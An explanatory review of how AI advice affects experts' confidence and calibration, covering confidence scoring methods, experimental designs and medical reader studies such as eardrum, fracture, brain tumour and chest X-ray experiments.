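# How AI assistance changes experts' confidence in their own judgments

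## What a confidence report is and how it is scored

Doctors, analysts and other experts increasingly judge cases with advice from an AI. A radiologist may read an X-ray while a program marks areas that could be tumours, and an intensive-care physician may weigh a treatment that a program recommends. Researchers who study such work record the expert's answer, and some also ask how confident the expert is in it. The advice can change the answer, the confidence or both. When an expert becomes more confident after seeing the advice, the increase is deserved if the expert has also become more likely to be right by about the same amount. Checking this takes many cases with known answers, because the result of a single case can't show whether a stated confidence of 80% was too high.

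### Confidence, accuracy and trust

Confidence is a person's reported estimate of how likely their answer is to be right. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the study's reference standard, which can itself be a matter of opinion. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. They counted a finding as present when at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it. A participant who spotted a real finding that most of the panel had missed would have been marked wrong.

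An unaided judgment is the answer a person gives before or without AI advice, and an assisted judgment is the one they give with it.

Trust, meaning how far a person relies on or believes the AI, is easy to confuse with confidence in one's own judgment. A physician can think a program excellent and still doubt the diagnosis she has just made with its help. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured the two separately. Participants planned events such as a camping trip, and gave separate ratings of their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information. Much of the literature measures only trust, so a finding that clinicians trust a system more does not show how sure they are of their own answers. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán,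 Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies and noted that most papers in the area concentrate on understanding, trust and performance, without agreed definitions.

### Ratings and probabilities

Clinical experiments have seldom measured confidence. Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023), in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, found 29 experiments, published up to 2022, that compared clinicians with and without a machine-learning aid. Three of them recorded something like confidence, each on a different scale. One used 1 to 5, another used 1 to 100, and the third used 0 to 100 to rate how "obvious" the diagnosis on a tissue slide was.

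Suppose a surgeon rates her confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, and her average rating goes from 6 to 8 after she sees the AI's advice. If she used the scale the same way both times, her confidence has risen. But calling her overconfident because she is right on only 70% of the cases assumes that 8 out of 10 means an 80% chance of being right, and she never agreed to that reading. The assumption also fails at the bottom of the scale when she is choosing between two diagnoses. Guessing is right half the time, so if she really thought her diagnosis was only 20% likely to be right, she should have picked the other one.

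Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that a confidence rating of "4" means little outside its own experiment, whereas researchers can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often answers given at that level are right. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, therefore asked people to report their confidence in a two-choice task on a slider from 50% to 100%, and told them that anyone less than 50% sure might want to switch answers.

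Some clinical studies instead ask for the probability of the disease, which must be converted into confidence in the answer. A radiologist who gives the disease a 20% probability and calls it absent has 80% confidence in that answer.

### The scores

Let *f* be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let *c* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest score compares the two averages:

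Overconfidence = mean *f* − mean *c*

A negative result is underconfidence. A person can reach zero and still be badly off, by being too sure on hard cases and not sure enough on easy ones, since the two errors cancel. Calibration is the closer match between stated confidence and accuracy at each level: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. To measure it, Ma and colleagues sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

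ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

An error of zero is a perfect score. Because the error cannot be negative, chance alone pushes it above zero when the bins hold few answers, even for a perfectly calibrated person.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so researchers can compute it from 1-to-10 ratings as well as from probabilities. Psychologists call this version "type 2" because it compares confidence with whether the person's own answer was right. Medical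 papers often report a "type 1" AUROC, which measures how well a person's judgments separate states of the world, such as how well a reader's scores separate sick patients from healthy ones.

They do need a confidence rating for each case. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* calls a person calibrated overall if she guesses at the end of a session that she got 75% right, and she did. But that single estimate doesn't show which answers she doubted. Fleming and Lau warn that such ratings cannot separate a general habit of high or low confidence from an inability to tell one's good answers from one's bad ones.

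The Brier score takes in calibration and discrimination together:

Brier score = mean of (*f* − *c*)²

Lower is better. A person who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Fleming and Lau give a standard way to split the score into parts:

Brier score = *O* + *C* − *R*

*O* is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), which is largest when half the answers are wrong. *C*, the miscalibration, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, averaged over all answers. *R*, the resolution, is the squared gap between accuracy at each level and overall accuracy, averaged in the same way. *R* is larger when right and wrong answers are better separated by confidence level.

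### One hundred cases, scored four ways

A hypothetical expert decides 100 two-choice cases. Unaided, she gives 50 answers at 80% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 answers at 60%, of which 30 are right. With an AI's advice, she gives 80 answers at 90%, of which 62 are right, and 20 answers at 60%, of which 12 are right.

| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (40 + 30) ÷ 100 = 70% | (62 + 12) ÷ 100 = 74% |
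| Mean confidence | (50 × 80% + 50 × 60%) ÷ 100 = 70% | (80 × 90% + 20 × 60%) ÷ 100 = 84% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 10 points |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The Brier score gives a right answer at 80% confidence a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 and a wrong one a penalty of 0.8² = 0.64. At 60% confidence the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36, and at 90% they are 0.01 and 0.81.

- Unaided: (40 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.64 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36) ÷ 100 = 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20
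- Assisted: (62 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36) ÷ 100 = 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20

The AUROC is calculated from every pair of one right and one wrong answer. Without the AI, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 40 × 20 = 800 of them, and the two tie in 40 × 10 + 30 × 20 = 1,000. With the AI, there are 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 62 × 8 = 496 of them, and the two tie in 62 × 18 + 12 × 8 = 1,212.

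- Unaided: (800 + 500) ÷ 2,100 = 0.62
- Assisted: (496 + 606) ÷ 1,924 = 0.57

The Brier score surprisingly stays the same because the expert's gain in accuracy exactly cancels the loss in the quality of her confidence. *O* falls from 0.210 to 0.192 because she makes fewer mistakes. *C* rises from 0 to 0.0125 because only 77.5% of the answers she gave at 90% confidence are right, and *R* drops from 0.010 to 0.005.

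From the same 100 cases, a researcher who published only the accuracy would report that the AI helped, one who published only the Brier score would report no effect, and one who published only the AUROC would report harm. A reader therefore needs at least the accuracy, the mean confidence on a probability scale, and some measure of discrimination.

The fall in AUROC is more meaningful than it looks, because better accuracy would normally raise it. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on existing laboratory data and found that AUROC rises strongly as a task gets easier. The laboratory tasks became easier through changes to the stimulus, though, and advice may not work in the same way. Each AUROC in the example also has a standard error of about 0.05, so a drop of this size from a single expert could be luck. Rahnev also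 split each person's answers into two halves and found that the scores from the halves correlated at only 0.42 on average when he used 50 answers, against 0.86 with 100. Many experiments on AI advice collect far fewer answers than that from each person, so they can support conclusions only about groups.

This matters for overseers, the people who label, rate or check AI outputs for training, evaluation or monitoring, because a project may use their confidence to decide which labels to use and which to recheck. If the expert in the example were an overseer, rechecking only the answers she was 60% confident in would cover 20 of her 30 unaided errors, but only 8 of the 26 she made with the AI.

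### Three experimental designs

To show that the advice changed any of these scores, researchers must compare judgments made with it to judgments made without it. They do this in three main ways.

In a before-and-after design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, each person answers a case, states how confident they are, sees the advice and answers again. Because this records what the person thought just before the advice arrived, researchers can spot both deference and false confirmation. Deference is adopting the AI's answer over one's own whether or not the AI is right. False confirmation occurs when the expert is wrong and the AI makes the same mistake, so the agreement looks like support.

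One weakness is that people give the second answer after looking at the case again, which might raise their confidence even without advice. A second look without advice is the natural control, but it is hard to make neutral. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), some participants saw the message "No advice available" and then the same decision again, with their first choice already filled in. The researchers did not treat this as a plain absence of advice, because people inevitably come up with some reason why the AI gave none.

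Committing to a first answer changes what people do next. Fogliato and colleagues showed some radiologists the AI's findings at once and others only after they had made a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis. Those who saw the findings at once felt more strongly that the AI had increased their confidence. The study had 19 participants, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but a before-and-after study may well understate the AI's influence in a clinic where its marks are on the image from the start. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US regulator's guidance to makers of software that marks up radiology images, also lists the timing of the marks among the factors that can affect how clinicians perform.

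A second design uses separate groups, one with the AI and one without, so participants don't have to commit to an answer first or see any case twice. Assignment must be random, and two studies by Colombatto and colleagues show why. In the first, 200 people could request the AI's text or decline it. Those who declined gained more confidence in themselves over the task, but they had also been surer of themselves at the start, so the gain may not have come from working alone. When the researchers assigned 300 people at random, the pattern reversed, and they concluded that receiving advice raises self-confidence. The evidence for that rise is thin. Among people who started at an average level, the two groups finished equally confident, and the conclusion rests on a small difference in how closely final confidence followed initial confidence (p = 0.042). The reversal is still a good reason to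 distrust any comparison between people who chose to use an AI and people who didn't.

Randomly assigned groups need to be large to be comparable, which is difficult with specialists. Most of the experiments that Nuutinen and Leskelä reviewed had between 2 and 16 clinicians, so two groups could easily differ by chance. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) offers a compromise. It randomly assigned clinicians to different types of AI, gave each clinician four cases, and withheld the advice on one case picked at random. This gives an unaided baseline for the whole group, but a single unaided case cannot show whether any one clinician is calibrated.

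The third design is the crossover, in which every participant reads every case both with and without AI, in sessions some time apart. It is common in reader studies, where clinicians diagnose a fixed set of cases whose true diagnosis is known. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers read two sets of brain scans in each of two sessions, an average of 45 days apart. One set had AI marks in the first session, and the other set had them in the second. Each reader is compared with themselves, so differences between readers don't distort the result, and switching the marks between sets means that neither condition always comes first.

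The gap between sessions, called the washout, gives readers time to forget the cases. It ranged from a few hours to two months in the studies that Nuutinen and Leskelä covered, and from one week to six months in those that *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* covered. Readers may remember difficult cases for a long time, and confidence has the most room to change on those cases. A very long gap is also a problem, because readers gain experience or change their diagnostic criteria in the meantime.

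A washout does not correct for a fixed order of conditions. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays under four conditions, always starting without AI. The researchers had good reason to use this order, since seeing AI results earlier could have influenced the unaided reading. But any extra confidence in the later sessions could come from the AI or from practice with the films and the task, and the design cannot separate the two.

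## How confidence changed in medical reader studies

Clinicians working without AI are usually a little too sure of their diagnoses, and on difficult cases they can be much too sure. A small rise in confidence after AI advice could add to this overconfidence, or it could ease a hesitant reader's needless doubts.

### Calibration without AI

*80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Tzur Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew article for the news site ynet, describes a study published in *Radiology* from the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam medical centre in Israel. Twenty-eight radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, judged whether the bone in each of 48 X-rays had a tumour or was normal. On the hardest cases they were right only about 37% of the time, but their confidence was still about 80%.

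Participants did worse on the hard cases than the 50% expected from guessing, so something in those X-rays pointed them to the wrong answer. That may be why they stayed confident, since a misleading image may not seem difficult. However, the 43-point gap isn't a reliable measure of overconfidence in ordinary practice. If researchers choose hard cases by how often readers get them wrong, that choice creates part of the gap.

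Other studies found a milder form of this mismatch, with confidence falling less than accuracy on harder cases. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns got 65% of easy cases right and 40% of difficult ones, but their mean confidence rating fell only from 6.3 to 5.4. Their confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, 70% of participants correctly diagnosed one mouth lesion and only 35% correctly diagnosed another. Mean confidence was 7.2 out of 10 for the first and 6.3 for the second. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* cites an earlier experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which doctors became more overconfident as cases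 got harder, although the researchers had expected confidence to fall along with accuracy.

People can also doubt their judgment when they are right. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of facial skin lesions, participants' accuracy roughly tracked how difficult they found a case but didn't seem to track their confidence. They were right every time on many of the "easy" lesions, even where they called themselves "not confident".

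The best figures for a typical mix of cases come from *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026). Just under 70 dermatologists, residents and medical students chose one of three diagnoses for each of 50 skin images and rated their confidence from 33% (chance) to 100%. Dermatologists were overconfident by 6.3 percentage points, residents by 5.5 and students by 14.8.

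Helm and colleagues also measured discrimination, using a gamma correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right. Gamma was 0.35 for dermatologists, 0.23 for residents and 0.07 for students. A gamma of 0.35 means that when a right and a wrong answer had different confidence ratings, the right one had the higher rating about two times in three. For students, the right answer had the higher rating barely more than half the time, a result the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

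Dermatologists and residents were about equally accurate, but they differed most clearly in how they handled doubt. When dermatologists were unsure, they were more likely to order a test, ask a colleague or start treatment. This link was much weaker among residents. Ten of the images showed melanomas, and in 12% of the answers about these, the participant both missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing.

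Experience also seems to improve calibration. In *Measuring and teaching confidence calibration among radiologists*, 60 radiologists estimated from knee scans the probability that a ligament was torn, and those with more years of experience were better calibrated. *Improving the relationship between confidence and competence*, a review written for radiology training, found overconfidence more common than underconfidence, particularly among less competent people.

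### Studies in which both rose

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 Swedish primary-care doctors and medical students, far more readers than most experiments of this kind. They looked at 21 photographs of eardrums, diagnosed each as an acute middle-ear infection, fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection, or a normal ear, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Straight afterwards they saw the same photographs in a new order, with a probability for each diagnosis that appeared to come from an AI but that the researchers had made up. The correct diagnosis had the highest probability for 18 images, and a wrong one did for the other 3.

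With the AI, accuracy rose from 64% to 75% and mean confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2. The gain in accuracy may be smaller, because the paper's tally of individual decisions gives an accuracy of about 70% with the AI. Some of the rise in confidence may also come from looking a second time, since everyone did the unaided round first.

In *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training* (Meetschen, Salhöfer and colleagues, 2024), four radiology residents in Essen, Germany, read 200 X-rays, half of which had at least one fracture. Each resident read every image only once, using commercial fracture-detection software on 100 of them and working alone on the other 100. Two residents had the software for one half of the images, and the other two had it for the other half. Sensitivity, the share of real fractures that the residents found, rose from 58% without the software to 77% with it.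 Specificity, the share of fracture-free cases that they correctly cleared, changed little, from 77% to 79%.

The residents rated their confidence from 1 ("very confident") to 6 ("very uncertain"), so the change from 1.72 to 1.53 is a rise in confidence. Their initial confidence is more worrying than the rise, because when working alone they rated themselves close to "very confident" while missing two in every five fractures.

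*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised crossover study of 11 consultant radiologists at London hospitals, who had 5 to 20 years of experience. Radiologists often inject a contrast agent during a brain scan because some tumours then light up. In this study, they had to predict whether a tumour would light up from scans taken before the injection. Each judged 100 patients, with and without a model trained for the task. With the model, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.3% and confidence from 6.88 to 7.23 out of 10. Eight of the 11 became more accurate, one stayed the same and two got slightly worse. They also worked faster, taking about 31 seconds per case instead of 46.

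### Studies in which only one rose, or neither

Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment, led by Susanne Gaube of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, in which AI advice made internal medicine and emergency physicians significantly more accurate at reading chest X-rays. Radiologists given the same advice improved only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, but they became more confident. The AI had annotated the images, so the extra confidence may have come partly from the annotations. Melanoma experiments by Chanda and colleagues separate the effect of annotations from the effect of the prediction itself.

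In one study of head CT scans, done before the current generation of AI, accuracy rose but confidence did not. In *Faster and Better* (Finck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2022), four neuroradiologists sorted 80 scans into normal and pathological, with and without a program that labelled each scan and highlighted unusual areas. The two readings were four weeks apart. With the program, correct classifications rose from 309 to 317 out of 320, and reading time fell by 15.7%. Confidence stayed at about 4.3 out of 5 for the two less experienced readers and 4.6 for the other two.

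Lawrenz, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors*, showed two radiologists the evidence for each tumour in three steps. The radiologists first saw standard MRI scans, then images taken after a contrast injection, and finally a machine-learning score between 0 (benign) and 1 (malignant). At each step they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it as "equivocal", "probably" or "consistent with", the last being the most confident.

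The share of top-confidence ratings rose from 26% to 39% when readers saw the contrast images, and to 42% when they also saw the AI's score. Accuracy went from 74% to 73% to 76%. The larger rise in confidence therefore came with images that did not improve accuracy, although the comparison is slightly inexact because readers made 100 diagnoses at the first step and 84 at each of the other two. The AI's score added only two top-confidence ratings and three correct diagnoses, too few to count as a change in confidence or accuracy.

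| Pattern | Study | Readers and cases | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | Hedman and colleagues | 259 doctors and students, 21 eardrum images | 3.9 → 4.2 of 6 | 64% → 75% |
| Both rise | Meetschen and colleagues | 4 residents, 200 X-rays | 1.72 → 1.53 (1 = most confident, 6 = least) | Sensitivity 58% → 77%, specificity 77% → 79% |
| Both rise | Ruffle and colleagues | 11 radiologists, 100 brain scans each | 6.88 → 7.23 of 10 | 69.8% → 74.3% |
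| Only confidence rises | Gaube's radiologists, in Morton | Radiologists, chest X-rays | Higher | No significant change |
| Only accuracy rises | Finck and colleagues | 4 neuroradiologists, 80 head CT scans | About 4.3 and 4.6 of 5, with or without AI | 96.6% → 99.1% |
| Neither clearly changes | Lawrenz and colleagues, effect of the AI score | 2 radiologists, 84 diagnoses | Top ratings 39% → 42% | 73% → 76% |

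### What separates the patterns

How much accuracy improved depended largely on how much better the AI was than the people using it. The invented AI for eardrums was right 86% of the time, against 64% for the participants. The fracture software on its own found 93% of fractures, against 58% for the residents, and the brain tumour model was 82% accurate, against 70% for its users. All three groups improved. The score for myxoid tumours was right 78% of the time, against 74% for the radiologists' consensus, so the radiologists had little to gain from it.

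Confidence did not always rise most where accuracy did. In Hedman and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by 20 points, from 46% to 66%, on ears with fluid behind the eardrum, the hardest of the three diagnoses, but by only 5 points on normal ears. Mean confidence rose by 0.3 in both cases. In Ruffle and colleagues' study, confidence rose most for tumours larger than 5 cm³, while accuracy improved mainly for those between 0.5 and 10 cm³ and changed little for the very largest. Readers may simply find it easier to feel sure about a large tumour.

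The effect of experience varies between studies. The most experienced of Meetschen and colleagues' four residents gained almost nothing from the software, but that is one person with two years of training. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* describes a brain MRI study in which a language model improved accuracy less for more experienced readers. Among Hedman and colleagues' participants, however, accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points and confidence by 0.2 to 0.3 in every group, from students to doctors with 11 or more years of practice.

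Ruffle and colleagues found that radiologists with more years of experience were significantly more accurate when they used an AI model, but found no significant relationship between experience and accuracy without it. The more experienced radiologists were also more confident, and this link was stronger with the model. Perhaps they were better at judging when to follow its output, but with 11 participants this is only a suggestion.

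Experience also gave less protection against bad advice than Hedman and colleagues conclude. On the three images where the AI was wrong, the most experienced doctors' accuracy dropped from 56% to 36%, the largest fall in percentage points of any group, although the paper says incorrect suggestions did not mislead them. They still did better than everyone else on those images because they had started far ahead. Thirty-four doctors and three images are too few to show which group is most easily misled.

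The head CT study found no change in confidence, but it could easily have missed a small rise. Its two less experienced neuroradiologists started about 83% of the way up the confidence scale. A rise of the same relative size as the fracture residents' would have been only 0.15 points for them, and the study had 160 readings per condition. A ceiling effect could also explain the result, because a reader who already gives most scans 5 out of 5 cannot report feeling surer. However, the fracture residents started about 86% of the way up their scale, and their ratings still rose.

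Finck and colleagues offer a different explanation that doesn't depend on the scale. Most serious errors in radiology are findings that the reader overlooks, and readers can't feel unsure about something they haven't noticed. In their study, readers missed 30 of 356 individual abnormalities without the program and 17 with it. Catching 13 more improved the reports, but the readers had never doubted the reports that lacked those findings. If this is right, confidence will be a poor guide to the value of any tool used mainly to catch oversights.

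### Whether the extra confidence was earned

Ruffle and colleagues tested most directly whether radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy. They grouped answers by confidence rating on a 10-point scale and fitted a line to the accuracy at each rating. If each step on the scale stands for 10 percentage points of probability, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points per step when calibration is perfect. It rose by 5.1 without the model and by 10.5 with it. The average distance from perfect calibration also fell with the model, from 17 percentage points to 9.

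On the same reading of the scale, mean confidence rose by 3.5 points and accuracy by 4.5, so the rise in confidence was justified for the group as a whole. It's less clear that individual radiologists got better at knowing when they were right. The analysis pools all 11, and when using the model, the more experienced ones were both more confident and more accurate. That alone would make the line steeper, even if no individual had improved in this way. Separate lines for each radiologist would show whether individuals had improved, although with 100 answers per person those lines would be rather uncertain.

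The myxoid tumour study allows a similar check because Lawrenz and colleagues published accuracy at different levels of confidence. Top-confidence diagnoses were right 96% of the time with the standard scans, 91% with the contrast images and 94% with the AI's score. The radiologists used the top rating more often without making it much less reliable. If "equivocal" and "probably" are treated as one level, the counts also give rough AUROCs of 0.65, 0.68 and 0.71, in the same order. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance, but there is no sign that the AI's score made the radiologists' confidence less informative.

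In the eardrum study, the effect of AI assistance depended on whether the AI was right. On the 18 images where it was right, accuracy rose from 67% to 83% and confidence from 4.0 to 4.3. On the three where it was wrong, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, but confidence stayed at 3.2. Participants' confidence still partly reflected their accuracy, since they were less confident about those three images even without the AI, and the gap in confidence between the two sets widened from 0.8 to 1.1 points with it. But the gap in accuracy more than doubled, from 26 to 58 percentage points.

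Four of these studies gave figures for a rise in confidence. Two of them, by Hedman and colleagues and by Meetschen and colleagues, reported average confidence and average accuracy but did not test whether the two matched answer by answer. Both teams had collected a confidence rating for every answer along with the correct diagnosis, so they could have used their existing data to show accuracy at each confidence rating, with and without the AI.

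## Agreement and disagreement with the AI

Experts usually become more confident when an AI gives the same answer as they do, and less confident when it gives a different one. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues measured these changes using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. They had 30 junior doctors at a Czech hospital, half training in cardiology and half in other specialties, read the same 100 ECGs in three rounds, four weeks apart, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. In one round the doctors worked unaided. In another, each ECG came with one proposed diagnosis, like those that ECG machines print, and the doctors could confirm it or write their own. The researchers had deliberately made half of the proposals wrong.

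A doctor who read an ECG correctly in that round had either agreed with a correct proposal or rejected a wrong one. The correct readings therefore show how agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal each affected confidence.

| Mean confidence in correct readings | No proposal | Proposal agreed | Proposal disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology trainees | 7.95 | 8.40 | 7.76 |
| Other trainees | 6.96 | 7.47 | 7.05 |

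Agreeing with the AI raised doctors' confidence by about half a point in both groups. Disagreeing lowered it by 0.2 points among the cardiology trainees and did not change it among the others. The real effect of disagreement is probably larger, because the ECGs that doctors read correctly despite a wrong proposal from the AI are likely to be the easier ones, on which they would have been more confident anyway.

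### How much agreement is worth

Suppose an expert is right on 70% of two-choice cases and an AI on 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 30% × 20% = 6% of cases. If they tend to get the same hard cases wrong, the share is higher, say 14%.

| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 64 |
| Only the expert right | 14 | 6 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 16 |
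| Both wrong | 6 | 14 |
| Expert right when they agree | 56 ÷ 62 = 90% | 64 ÷ 78 = 82% |
| Expert right when they disagree | 14 ÷ 38 = 37% | 6 ÷ 22 = 27% |

In general, let *p* be the expert's accuracy, *q* the AI's accuracy and *w* the share of cases on which both are wrong. Both are then right on *p* + *q* − 1 + *w* of the cases, and the correct confidence in the expert's original answer is:

After agreement: (*p* + *q* − 1 + *w*) ÷ (*p* + *q* − 1 + 2*w*)

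After disagreement: (1 − *q* − *w*) ÷ (2 − *p* − *q* − 2*w*)

Odds make the update easier to apply to a single case. An expert who is 70% sure has odds of 7 to 3. With independent errors, agreement from an AI that is right 80% of the time multiplies those odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which gives 28 to 3, or 90%. Disagreement divides the original odds by 4, which gives 7 to 12, or 37%. An expert who is 95% sure should drop only to 83% after a disagreement, so she should keep her answer.

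With the shared errors in the table, agreement multiplies the odds that the expert is right by only about 2, while disagreement divides them by about 6. Agreement is weaker evidence because the AI often makes the same mistakes as the expert. The AI is rarely wrong on a case that the expert gets right, so disagreement is a stronger sign that the expert has made a mistake.

An expert will be overconfident if she assumes that her errors are independent of the AI's when they are shared. Suppose she makes this mistake and always chooses the answer she then thinks more likely. When the AI agrees with her, which happens in 78% of cases, she is 90% confident and right 82% of the time. When it disagrees, she switches to its answer with 63% confidence and is right 73% of the time. Overall, her confidence averages 84% and her accuracy is 80%. She could discover the mistake if she knew her own accuracy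 and the AI's, because independent errors would produce agreement in only 62% of cases.

All of this applies to two-choice tasks, in which two readers who are both wrong must give the same answer. When there are many possible diagnoses, two mistaken readers may well give different ones, so agreement is better evidence that the answer is correct.

An expert and an AI that look at the same image may make the same error, since an odd shadow can mislead both. Koriat (2012) found a related pattern among people, whose confidence in an answer tracked how many others had chosen it rather than whether it was right, even though they didn't know what the others had chosen. On questions that most people got wrong, higher confidence went with wrong answers. An AI that makes the same common mistake on such a question will reassure people who are already overconfident.

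### How radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own

In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how professionals make this update. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, to judge chest X-rays from the records of 324 patients. The four conditions were the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 that uses only the image and gives a probability for each abnormality. The radiologists also gave probabilities, using a slider.

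Most participants saw each patient once. But 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings of a patient. Another 35 judged 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could use these two groups to see how the AI changed a radiologist's probability estimate for the same patient.

The reference standard counted an abnormality as present if five chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. The main measure was the distance between a radiologist's probability and this standard, so a radiologist who gave 80% to an abnormality that was present was off by 0.2. Like the Brier score, this measure depends on both confidence and accuracy.

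CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it did not significantly reduce their average distance from the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history reduced that distance by 4%. An AI that is more accurate than its users therefore does not always make them more accurate, despite the pattern in the smaller reader studies.

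The AI's average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure on their own also did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that there was no abnormality did worse.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated:

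Log odds with AI = *b* × evidence from AI + *d* × log odds without AI

Someone who updates correctly has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, and counts the AI's evidence only to the extent that it adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They also treated that evidence as independent of their own reading.

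Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can lead people to change their estimates in the wrong direction. Underweighting the AI's prediction cannot explain the harm by itself, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still improves. Suppose a radiologist sees a cloudy patch and estimates a 50% probability of disease, when only 15% of patients have the disease. The AI analyzes the same image and gives a probability of 30%. If she treats this as independent evidence, it seems to support the diagnosis because it is twice the usual rate. But the AI's estimate probably already takes into account the patch that worried her, and it is lower than hers, so she should become less sure. The radiologists in the study made this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, although they should have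 lowered them according to the model of correct updating.

The researchers also sorted the assessments by what a person who ignored the overlap would do. In 22% of them, such a person would move in the wrong direction, and the AI increased the radiologists' distance from the verdict by 0.043. In 54%, the person would move in the right direction but too far, and the AI increased the distance by 0.033. In the remaining 25%, the person would move in the right direction without going too far, and the AI reduced the distance by 0.111. Weighted by frequency, these effects add up to almost exactly zero.

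The weights also complicate the prediction that a second opinion makes people overconfident. In the two-choice example, an expert who used these weights would move from 70% to about 75% after the AI agreed and to about 59% after it disagreed. With shared errors, the correct figures are 82% and 27%, so the expert would be underconfident after agreement and far too confident after disagreement. This illustration is rough because the researchers fitted the model to probabilities of disease, and the calculation leaves out the model's constant term.

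Not knowing how good the AI was doesn't seem to explain why the radiologists gave it too little weight. Before starting, they read about the program's performance and saw its output for 50 example patients, and only 16% of those who answered a later survey thought it inaccurate. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The evidence for the zero average effect is stronger than the evidence for its explanation, because the researchers preregistered the experiment but not how they would estimate and choose between models. They conclude that, as long as people update this way, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

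### Opinions from other people

People underweight human opinions too. In four studies of pairs making numerical estimates, Minson (2011) found that people gave too little weight to a partner's estimate, especially when it was far from their own. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes a follow-up experiment in which working in a pair increased confidence, and the pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded more to outside input.

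Discussion can also raise confidence for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, found in three studies that people's confidence rose after they interacted with other decision makers, without a matching improvement in their decisions. The best explanation was that people had to justify their choices, and building a justification made the choices seem better. Gathering information from the other person did not explain the rise. In Minson's studies, however, discussion improved accuracy more than simply exchanging numbers did. People gained most when they asked about the basis for their partner's estimate instead of explaining their own.

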